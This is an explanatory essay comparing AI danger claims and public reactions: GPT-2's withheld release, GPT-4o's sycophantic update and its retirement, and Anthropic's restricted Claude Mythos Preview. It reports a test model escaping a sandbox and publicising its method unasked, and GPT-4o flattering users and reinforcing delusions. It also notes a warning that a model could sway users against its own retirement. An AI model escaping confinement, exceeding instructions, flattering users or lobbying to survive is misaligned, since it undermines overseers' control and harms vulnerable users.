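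Experiments can separate the effect of wording from the effect of opinion by randomly assigning people to different versions of a question. In Verasight's experiment on the stock-transfer proposal, support was 64% in the half of the sample told that Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, had proposed it, and 69% in the half told only that "a Senator" had. With about 845 people in each half, chance could produce a five-point gap. The gap was wider among Republicans, with 48% support among those who saw Sanders's name and 59% among those who did not. The result is only a rough guide to how people would treat a safety claim, because the proposal concerned who should own AI companies and a well-known politician provokes stronger feelings than most AI laboratories do.

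In three online experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed people headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which remained the greater worry. Claims about danger can therefore change opinion, at least briefly. To measure how much less people believe a claim because it comes from a company, an experimenter would have to show everyone the same claim about the same model and vary only who it was attributed to.

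## GPT-2 in 2019: a language model withheld as too dangerous

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced that it had trained a language model called GPT-2 and would not release the full version. A language model learns to predict the next word of a text, and it can write by doing this repeatedly. GPT-2 was trained on eight million web pages and had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers in a model that are set during training. When OpenAI gave it two sentences about scientists finding English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, GPT-2 continued the story, naming the species and adding an evolutionary biologist called Jorge Pérez from the University of La Paz.

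OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), named four possible misuses that worried the company: writing misleading news, impersonating others online, mass-producing abusive or fake social media posts, and automating spam and phishing. OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller model but withheld the training data, the training code and the full model's weights, the trained parameters needed to run it.

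OpenAI had little evidence that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release. It reported no misuse and no test of whether the model's writing would fool readers. Its evidence consisted of samples that its own staff had picked, and it admitted that even on familiar subjects such as Brexit, only about half of the attempts produced good samples. GPT-2 sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI also called the decision to withhold the model an experiment, said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and acknowledged that other researchers could build the same thing.

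Few of these hedges reached the public, and press coverage turned an uncertain judgement about a type of technology into a verdict on GPT-2. The announcement does not contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", but headlines that month did, including the World Economic Forum's *Scientists have made an AI that they think is too dangerous to release* (2019).

### Four sizes in nine months

OpenAI had at first promised only to discuss its decision again in six months, but in May it announced a staged release. It had released a model with 124 million parameters in February, and followed it with versions of 355 million in May, 774 million on 20 August and the full 1.5 billion on 5 November. Four university groups studied the larger versions early, under agreements with the company.

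One of those groups, at Cornell University, tested whether people believed the text. In August, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the New York Times. A person had chosen the better samples, as a propagandist would, so the result describes a human working with GPT-2. In the post releasing the 774-million-parameter model, OpenAI wrote that such findings made it more cautious about releasing language models.

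In a later Cornell survey, respondents rated the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small gap between the two largest models as a reason to release the full one. The gap also means that a model with nearly the same credibility score was already public by August.

OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the text generated by the full GPT-2 model, but judged it too inaccurate to use on its own. For example, if a website checked 100,000 articles, 1,000 of them written by GPT-2, and the detector classified 95% of each kind correctly, it would flag 950 of the GPT-2 articles but also 4,950 written by people. At 99.9% accuracy, the low end of what OpenAI thought a working system would need, it would flag 999 GPT-2 articles and 99 written by people.

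Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that misuse was possible by training versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists and anarchists. OpenAI found forum discussions of GPT-2's potential for spam and phishing, but no sign that anybody had acted on them. In its final report on the episode, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI attributed these discussions to the press coverage and saw no indication that the participants had the means to carry out their ideas. It also warned that it might be missing misuse, since skilled groups such as those backed by states are hard to observe.

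### The case against withholding

Many researchers who worked on language were annoyed from the start. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) summarised their complaints in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*: the model was nothing special, and OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to create hype. The first complaint had some basis, since GPT-2 scored 17.48 on one standard test of word prediction, where lower is better, and the previous record was 18.3. One researcher joked on Twitter that the improvement of 0.8 must be what made the model dangerous. But the test did not measure the ability to write long, coherent passages, which was what worried OpenAI. Toby Shevlane, who interviewed 42 members of the AI research community for an Oxford doctorate, concluded in *The Artefacts of Intelligence* that the quality of GPT-2's writing was new even though the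 methods were not.

Whether OpenAI was seeking publicity is harder to settle. It had given some journalists access before other scientists, and the digital rights group EFF criticised both this and "fear-mongering about vague threats". OpenAI was also moving away from its non-profit status and raising money, and its announcement ended with an invitation to apply for jobs. The Next Web, a technology news site, judged that OpenAI had manipulated the press, intentionally or not. OpenAI replied that it had not intended the conclusion journalists drew about this particular model.

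Shevlane offers an explanation for the publicity that does not depend on anyone's motives. A developer can justify withholding a model only by saying that it does something new, and scientists hear any claim of novelty as a claim to credit. OpenAI also wanted governments to start monitoring the technology, which would have been hard to request without publicity. The publicity is therefore consistent with both a sincere warning and marketing.

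Critics also made the more practical objection that withholding the model harmed open research. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* argued that suppressing access makes sense only for certain kinds of dangerous technology, and that withholding GPT-2 was unnecessary for safety and bad for later research. Rowan Zellers, a researcher at the University of Washington, told Shevlane that the greatest danger was in not releasing the model, because then nobody could work on defences. His team had found OpenAI's terms of access too restrictive, so in about two months it built its own system, Grover, which wrote fake news and could also be adapted to detect it.

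Zellers was right that OpenAI needed help. In April 2019, a member of its policy team warned a colleague that they were "nowhere near" having enough research to make good decisions about release. Zellers's faith in detectors was less well founded, since they help only if websites run them and readers care about the result. The Gradient also published an opposing article, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, which defended withholding the model on the grounds that fake media had never been so easy to make and that researchers must consider how people will misuse what they release.

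### Practising before it mattered

OpenAI staff gave Shevlane a second reason for the decision, which applied even if GPT-2 was not very dangerous. They expected much stronger models within a few years and thought that researchers, who were used to publishing everything, would need practice at withholding some of their work. A senior employee said the company wanted to withhold the model partly because of possible misuse and partly as "a symbolic thing". He argued that if researchers did not start changing their habits while the idea still seemed like a joke, they would not be ready in five years, when it would be very important.

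These interviews took place after the event, when OpenAI had reason to prefer an explanation that the lack of misuse would not undermine. But the February announcement had already described the decision as an experiment and a case study for future releases, so OpenAI did not invent this reason afterwards. The public, however, heard only about the danger. People who mistake a rehearsal for a real warning, and then see no harm, will pay less attention to the next warning. One AI researcher compared overstating what AI can do to running up credit card debt with the public's trust.

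In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had copied the full GPT-2 and would publish it unless somebody changed his mind. He told Shevlane that OpenAI had made the model "a myth", which made copying it more attractive. Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, described the possible misuses to him, but Leahy still leaned towards publishing. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe, told him that GPT-2 itself would do little harm but that the habit of caution was worth protecting. Leahy reversed his decision at once. His copy turned out to be much weaker than the original.

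### The copy from Brown University

On 22 August, two days after OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen put a replica of the full-sized model online for anyone to download. They were master's students at Brown University with no previous experience of language modelling. Their model scored slightly worse than the original on most tests of word prediction, but better than anything OpenAI had released. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, estimates that training it cost about $50,000 in computing. It argues that many people could do the same, so OpenAI's delay gave little protection, and that defenders needed such models to recognise machine-written text.

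The students could go ahead despite the cost because Google paid it. The company lent its own chips to researchers free of charge, and Gokaslan told Shevlane that Google wanted to show how well the chips trained large models. He said the Google team asked the students to release their model quietly, because it did not want a news story about Google handing out "dangerous compute". In September the software company Salesforce published a model slightly larger than GPT-2.

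After that, OpenAI could no longer keep the ability from anyone by withholding its own version. The senior employee admitted to Shevlane that the copies contributed to the decision to release. In November OpenAI noted that others had released larger models since August, and said it had kept to its schedule so that it would provide a complete test case of staged release. Shevlane calls the result "a partial success" that kept a comparable model from malicious users for about four to seven months.

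OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 also affected what other companies released. Hugging Face, a company committed to releasing AI openly, said it would not publish a larger model until OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 held back its own model out of respect for OpenAI's staff, although it thought they exaggerated the risk of fake news. The chipmaker NVIDIA trained a model more than five times the size of GPT-2 and published the code but not the weights. An OpenAI employee attributed this to fear of bad publicity, but that is a rival's account of NVIDIA's motives. AI21's statement is better evidence that a danger claim can change what a company releases, even when the company thinks the claim is exaggerated.

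### Judging a warning when nothing happens

In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The record does not support concluding either that the warning was false or that the delay worked.

From February to late August, hardly anyone outside OpenAI could use the full model, so the lack of harm in those months is no evidence of how dangerous it was. The weeks after the Brown release are a better test, because by then anybody could download an equivalent model. But OpenAI's November statement covers only about eleven of those weeks, and the company was better at spotting amateurs on public forums than professionals who kept quiet. The statement is therefore modest evidence that GPT-2 was not very dangerous, and it is not evidence about the stronger models that OpenAI also had in mind.

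OpenAI had also warned only that serious misuse was possible, and an uneventful year does little to refute that warning. Suppose one person had put the chance of serious misuse at 10% and another had put it at zero. The first person gave an uneventful year a 90% chance and the second gave it 100%, so the outcome favours the second person's estimate by only ten to nine. A single case can't decide between them, but a long run of similar warnings with no harm after any of them would begin to.

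The claim that the delay worked needs evidence that somebody would have misused GPT-2 in February, or that people used the extra months to prepare. The forum discussions don't show that misuse was likely, since the people involved seemed unable to carry out their plans. As for preparation, OpenAI's detector still fell well short of the accuracy the company had said was necessary. The announcement may even have attracted some of the interest it was meant to guard against, as it did with Leahy.

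Researchers can also test a warning without waiting for harm, by measuring how many readers the text fools, how often a detector catches it, and how much it costs to copy the model. OpenAI and its partners obtained the first two measurements only after the announcement, and two students supplied the third. If OpenAI had published such figures in February, its critics would have had something more definite to dispute than its motives.

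### The standard comparison

On the day OpenAI released the full model, The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release* (2019) used the phrase against the company, adding "It's out now". People who doubt a developer's danger claim have since usually cited GPT-2 as an example of a false alarm, as they did in 2026 when Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview. Three of the seven people who signed the GPT-2 announcement, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later helped found Anthropic.

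Kreps and McCain, who ran the Cornell surveys, drew the opposite lesson. They approved of the delay and expected the threat to democratic debate to grow as text generators improved. By then OpenAI had announced GPT-3, which took over 100 times as much computing to train as GPT-2. OpenAI kept the model's weights private and let customers send requests to the model on its servers, so that it could monitor their use and cut off their access. A member of its policy team told Shevlane that this followed up "some unfinished business from GPT-2".

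The cost of training also limits the comparison between GPT-2 and later models. Doubters in 2019 could replicate the withheld model on borrowed chips and examine it themselves, as two students did within about six months. Few people outside the largest companies could afford to do the same with its successors.

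## GPT-4o in 2025 and 2026: users who wanted a model kept

GPT-2 had no paying users when OpenAI withheld it. By 2025, about 500 million people a week were using OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, whose default model was GPT-4o, launched in May 2024. Twice in four months, users' reactions changed what OpenAI deployed. In April 2025, users complained that an update had made GPT-4o too flattering, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In August, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users after users objected.

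### The update that flattered

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version praised and agreed with people far too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. It also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger for somebody who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for them.

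Part of the cause was a change in training. In reinforcement learning, a model answers a prompt, several reward signals score the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often like being agreed with. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes had each looked beneficial individually, but together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

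The tests before release mostly looked good, and the model did well on OpenAI's standard sets of questions, including those about behaviour. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, however, said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for a while, and the tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI released the model because of the good test results, despite the testers' unease, and a week later called this "the wrong call".

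User ratings were a poor guide because the model was flattering the people who gave them. Someone who reads a stranger's conversation isn't being praised and can see at once that the model has called a bad business idea brilliant. When users shared their conversations, people the model hadn't flattered could judge its answers, which the A/B test had not allowed.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted five days. OpenAI listed user feedback among the signals it was watching but did not separate the effect of public complaints from that of its own monitoring. The complaints were loud, and the software developer Simon Willison, in a post of 30 April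 (Willison, 2025), called the fault "a big story" and said he had already heard from several journalists who wanted to cover it. Restoring the earlier version was also easy, because OpenAI still had it and ran both versions on its own servers.

The only account of the internal tests is OpenAI's own, but it is easier to believe because it embarrasses the company. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to let personality problems block a launch even when the measurements look good, and to announce small updates. It had not announced this update because it expected the change to be subtle, so users had no assurance claim to believe or doubt and judged the model by talking to it. OpenAI also admitted that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus. Its tests had concentrated on other dangers, much as the US Environmental Protection Agency's had in 1984.

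### Removed in August, back within days

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o for most users. During the launch demonstration, it had GPT-4o write its own eulogy (Wu, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, 2026). The company promoted GPT-5 as better at software engineering and less prone to making things up, but many users cared more about how it talked to them. One student told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend" (Lai, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, 2026). Within days Altman restored GPT-4o for paying users only (*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, 2026).

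Lai analysed 1,482 English posts that carried the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August. About 27% expressed emotional attachment to the model, and 13% described depending on it, mostly for work. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show what the protesters argued, not what ChatGPT's users in general wanted. Wu collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026 and used a language model to sort them by the reasons they gave. About 40% of the posts with enough text to classify gave a reason, and one post could count under two reasons.

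| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts giving a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support and continuity | 37% |
| Style and quality of its replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Wider public value and ethics | 25% |
| Personal support and shared history | 11% |

Subscribers argued that they had a right to choose between models because they had paid to do so, and one compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent who snatches a child's plate away and tells the child what it wants. This is a good argument for giving notice and offering options, but a weaker one for keeping a model forever, since companies often discontinue products.

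Users wanted continuity for work as well as for companionship. They had spent months learning how to get what they needed from GPT-4o and had built routines around it. One user Lai quotes, who ran a creative business, called losing it without notice "a huge blow". A Reddit user quoted in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) had relied on GPT-4o for sharp criticism of fiction, and complained that GPT-5 pretended to have read a story when it clearly hadn't. A longer transition would have addressed much of this complaint, or at least given people time to test whether another model could do the job.

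The claim that GPT-4o helped its users is harder to assess. Users described it as a friend, a refuge or the reason they were coping, and there is no reason to think most of them were lying. But the people who post under a hashtag for keeping a model are those who valued it most, and they could not know how they would have fared with a different one.

### The second removal

OpenAI kept GPT-4o available after August but restricted when it would answer. On 2 September it announced that it would send some sensitive conversations to another model, regardless of which model the user had selected. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed on 27 September that the switch could happen in the middle of a chat. A subscriber who had paid for GPT-4o could therefore lose it while confiding in it. This was a reasonable precaution if GPT-4o handled such conversations worse, but it took away what the most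 attached users valued and became a separate complaint.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and the vast majority of use had moved to GPT-5.2. OpenAI wrote that it had built what people liked about GPT-4o into GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including more warmth and settings for adjusting it, and that it wanted to focus on the models most people used. OpenAI did not give safety as a reason in the post.

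The 0.1% figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI did not publish the number of users behind it, and most users had no paid plan and so probably could not choose GPT-4o. The share must have been higher among subscribers who could. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported 500 million weekly users in April 2025. As a rough guide, 0.1% of that number would be 500,000 people, which is a lot of people to disappoint even though it is a tiny share of ChatGPT's audience.

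OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* confirm that the company retired GPT-4o on 13 February. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business, enterprise and education customers could use it until 3 April within Custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for a particular task). Wu found that #keep4o posts reached their highest level around the February retirement, above the August peak, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

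### The lawsuits over harm

While some users campaigned to keep GPT-4o, others and their families sued over it. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves, according to The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the families, describes the cases in its *Case Update* as arising from GPT-4o, which the plaintiffs call a defective product. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five deaths from the plaintiffs' motion, including those of a 16-year-old and a 17-year-old.

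One of the suits concerns Joe Ceccanti, who died at 48. His widow, Kate Fox, says he had used ChatGPT without trouble until GPT-4o arrived and then became delusional, according to Tech Justice Law's *Fox v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general who sued in October 2026 made similar complaints, citing sycophancy as a way of making users dependent.

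OpenAI has acknowledged that the April update, which was in use for about five days, reinforced negative emotions in ways it had not intended, and that such behaviour raises concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. As Wu notes, OpenAI also listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. That comparison covers GPT-4o more generally, but it is far from an admission that the model caused anyone's death.

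The courts have settled little so far. California coordinated the suits because they raise common questions, and that decision was not a ruling on their merits. A federal judge's April 2026 ruling in a separate suit, over a chatbot's alleged role in two deaths, only allowed the case to continue, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The coordinated group had grown to 33 suits by 1 December, as Focal News reported in *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The parties were still disputing whether ChatGPT is a product, which would expose OpenAI to stricter liability, or a service, as the company argues.

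The family in that report is suing over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib in April 2026. According to the suit, he began telling ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts in late March, more than a month after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the ordinary version of ChatGPT. If the allegations are true, retiring GPT-4o did not eliminate the danger, and at least some of the fault lies in how OpenAI designs its chatbot generally.

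The accounts in the suits, even if all accurate, cannot show how much more dangerous GPT-4o was than its successors. Among hundreds of millions of users, some would have died by suicide whichever model they used. Chat records can show what the model wrote to a person in crisis, which may be damning, but not what that person would have done otherwise. The protesters' stories have the same limitation, and both sets of stories could be true, since a manner that comforts one lonely person may deepen another's delusion. OpenAI could investigate much better than the plaintiffs or the protesters, for example by comparing how often each model encouraged users in distress to get help and how often it encouraged their false beliefs.

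### What a subscriber can change

In 1970, the economist Albert Hirschman argued that unhappy customers can leave or complain, which he called exit and voice. Lai and Wu both use this distinction to explain the protest. Complaints carry more weight when a company thinks the customers making them will otherwise leave. OpenAI restored GPT-4o to paying users, and later said it did so because some Plus and Pro subscribers had asked for more time and preferred the model's warmth. This is what one would expect if OpenAI was worried about losing subscriptions, but it isn't proof. Social media posts don't show how many people cancelled, and a company might also reverse an unpopular change simply because it realises it moved too fast.

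The February protest was louder than the one in August but achieved less, so the number of posts was a poor measure of the protesters' power. By February, OpenAI had given two weeks' notice and made its newer models warmer, and most users had moved to them. The protest most likely achieved less because OpenAI had much less business to lose.

Users pushed OpenAI towards a safer model in April, then in August back towards one that OpenAI itself associated with more emotional reliance. In November, while OpenAI was still offering GPT-4o to subscribers, a member of its technical staff who posts as roon called it "an insufficiently aligned model", meaning one that does not reliably behave as it should, and hoped it would die soon. The post, which was later deleted, shows that one employee thought customers should not have the model.

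A further worry about letting attached users decide is a researcher's warning, reported in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), that a model tuned to people's emotions can influence them to oppose its retirement. Users' approval would then help shape the model in training and later help keep it in service, without anyone having checked whether the model was good for them. Still, attachment alone is weak evidence of harm, since patients also campaign to keep good doctors.

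Customers can act only on what they notice, such as a chatbot's tone. The people a chatbot harms may be the last to complain. For example, a user whose delusions it supports may give it a thumbs-up every time. The April update was bad enough that strangers could see the problem in a single conversation, but a milder version might have passed the A/B test and stayed in use for months.

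## Claude Mythos Preview in 2026: a danger claim and the tests of it

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to put the model on general sale, so almost nobody could judge it by talking to it, as users could with GPT-4o. The main reason for the restriction was the model's skill at hacking. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), AI models could now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious ones in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

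Anthropic claimed that the model could find vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let someone make a program do what its makers never intended, and develop exploits, which are working methods of using those flaws. It wrote that the model had found nearly all of these vulnerabilities, and developed many exploits, without human steering. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread before long and warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe.

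Anthropic intended Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start. The company gave the model to 11 named partners: the cloud providers Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers NVIDIA, Apple, Cisco and Broadcom, the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the non-profit Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, promised up to $100 million in free use, and donated $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software. Anthropic wrote that it eventually aimed to make models of the same class widely available, once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs.

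### What Anthropic published and what it held back

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states in a footnote that the company's safety framework had not required it to restrict Mythos Preview. Few readers will have reached that footnote in the 244-page document. Under the framework, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from the model as low, both from chemical and biological weapons and from the model acting against its makers' intentions. The restriction was voluntary, and no published rule determined when it should end.

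The system card also contained a story well suited to headlines. During a test, a simulated user told an earlier version of the model to escape from a locked-down computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. It succeeded, and the researcher received the email while eating a sandwich in a park. The model then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. Anthropic noted that the model had not gained access to its own weights and that all the severe incidents of this kind involved earlier versions. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview mainly because of what people might instruct it to do, but a reader could easily take this story of a model exceeding its instructions as proof of that danger.

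Anthropic held back most of the evidence for its main claim. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that over 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unfixed, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. They acknowledged that withholding the details made some of their claims hard to verify. As a partial remedy, they published cryptographic hashes, short codes calculated from the withheld documents. Once Anthropic releases a document, anyone can recalculate its hash to confirm that the company had the same text in April. Until then, readers cannot tell from the hash whether the document describes a serious flaw. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw.

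The cases it did describe were specific enough for other experts to examine. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another had survived for 16 years in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times. Carlini and colleagues wrote that the FFmpeg flaw was not critical and would be hard to turn into an attack. They also reported that the run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, and the full search of a thousand runs cost nearly $20,000.

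In the most striking result, Mythos Preview produced working exploits for flaws in part of the Firefox browser 181 times. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. According to the system card, Anthropic had removed the barrier that normally separates a browser from the rest of the computer, and almost every success relied on the same two flaws, which Firefox's makers had already fixed. The result therefore shows that Mythos Preview could reliably exploit flaws that its predecessor could hardly exploit at all, but not that it had found 181 ways into Firefox. When Anthropic took those two flaws out of the test, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models.

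### The missing error rate

Heidy Khlaaf, an expert on AI and cybersecurity, objected that Anthropic had not given false-positive rates, which measure how often a tool reports a flaw that isn't there. In *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, published on his security blog flyingpenguin, Davi Ottenheimer also complained that the system card's section on hacking contained neither an error rate nor a count of the vulnerabilities. The word "thousands" appeared once in the card's 244 pages, in reference to transcripts that Anthropic had reviewed for another purpose.

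Error rates matter because somebody has to check every report. Suppose one tool reports 100 flaws, of which 90 are real, and another reports 1,000, of which 100 are real. The second finds ten more real flaws, but the volunteers who maintain the software have to read 900 false alarms instead of 10. curl, an open-source program that transfers data over the internet, had already stopped paying for bug reports because it received so many worthless ones.

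Carlini and colleagues reported that professional security contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Tom's Hardware objected, in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super hacker, it's a sales pitch*, that the claim of thousands of severe flaws relied on these 198 reviews. A sample of that size would be large enough if it were random, since it would put the rate of agreement within about four or five percentage points. But Anthropic described a process that sent the most severe reports to human reviewers first, so the sample was probably not random, and agreement may have been lower among the rest. Carlini and colleagues wrote that there would be over a thousand more critical flaws "if these results hold", a condition the announcement left out.

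Anthropic later published figures that answered part of Khlaaf's objection. According to Ottenheimer, the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical. People had checked 1,752, and 90.6% of those were real. Nearly 1,600 confirmed flaws is a large number, and an error rate of about one in ten is low enough for maintainers to tolerate. But Ottenheimer pointed out that the 23,019 figure, the one most likely to catch a reader's eye, was the model's own unchecked count. The error rate for the remaining reports was unknown and could have been higher.

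Some developers suspected that Anthropic limited access because Mythos Preview took too much computing power to offer to everyone. The price makes this plausible. Once their credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (words or parts of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced, several times the price of Opus 4.6. But a company short of computing power can also reduce demand by charging more, so a shortage does not fully explain why Anthropic refused to sell the model to most customers at any price. Anthropic could have been both short of computing power and concerned about the model's danger, and it did not publish the capacity figures outsiders would have needed to judge.

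Commentators who had not used the model disagreed about how far to trust the danger claim. Willison (2026) accepted the case for caution in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, thought Mythos might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned to do better on a few tests, and in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* he argued for almost entirely discounting AI companies' claims about their own products. That rule is sensible for a customer deciding what to buy, but it works less well for a bank deciding whether to update its software sooner, because the bank loses little if the warning is exaggerated and a lot if it ignores an accurate one.

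Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, wrote in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* that the danger was probably smaller than Anthropic had suggested, and pointed readers to Khlaaf's comments. But he also called the company's restraint admirable and warned that a rival might have released a similar model. He concluded that governments should oversee releases, since the public could not tell a justified alarm from an advertisement. His later posts tend to obscure the position he took in April.

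### Small models and isolated code

The most widely cited test against Anthropic's claim came from AISLE, a start-up with its own AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave code containing two of the flaws Anthropic had showcased to eight small or cheap models, most of which anyone can download. All eight recognised a serious flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system often used on servers. The smallest used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. The OpenBSD flaw was harder, and only one model worked out the full chain of errors behind it. Fort concluded that the advantage in this field lies in the whole system built around a model, including the people who check its output, not in the model alone.

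*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* names the security expert Bruce Schneier, Ottenheimer, Marcus and Newport among the people who quoted Fort's work. The result was weaker than many of them implied, because Fort had shown the models the faulty function and explained what it did. Mythos Preview had started with the whole program and a short request to find a vulnerability. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared Fort's test to telling a needle from a single straw instead of finding it in a haystack. Fort had said plainly that his tests did not show small models could find and exploit the flaw from start to finish.

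A reader, Chase Brower, then ran a better check by giving one of the small models the corrected version of the FreeBSD code. It still reported a vulnerability. Fort repeated this with six models, three times each, and published the results two days after Anthropic's announcement. The models flagged the faulty code in all 18 runs, but they also flagged the corrected code in 12 of 18. Only OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. A model that gives the same answer for both versions has not shown that it recognises the flaw.

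AISLE's next experiment, described in *System Over Model*, was a stronger challenge. A simple program used small models to scan an entire codebase without being told where to look, and it repeatedly detected the same FreeBSD flaw. AISLE already knew about this flaw, which could have influenced how it designed the program, but the program also found new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. This supports Fort's view that finding vulnerabilities did not require a restricted model.

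Fort also asked the small models how an attacker could exploit the FreeBSD flaw despite a limit on the amount of data it let through. None of them found Mythos Preview's solution. Several proposed others, but Fort did not test them. He suggested that the difference between Mythos Preview and the small models might lie in this sort of inventive engineering. Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) also emphasized exploitation, writing in May in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the model's ability to turn vulnerabilities into complete attacks had concerned them most. The April announcement gave similar weight to finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them, so critics could fairly attack the claims about finding them, although these mattered less to Anthropic's decision.

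### The British government's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, had access to Mythos Preview and so did not have to rely on Anthropic's description. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, covers two kinds of test. In the first, a model has to break into a small system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

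The other kind of test is closer to a real attack. AISI had built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to take full control. The institute estimated that this would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in three of its ten attempts, and averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which imitates the systems that run industrial equipment. It got stuck on that network's ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

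AISI said its test networks were easier targets than real ones because the model started with access to them, nobody was defending them, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once somebody had given it access to their networks, but it could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The tests may also have underestimated the model, because its results were still improving when it reached AISI's limit on computing.

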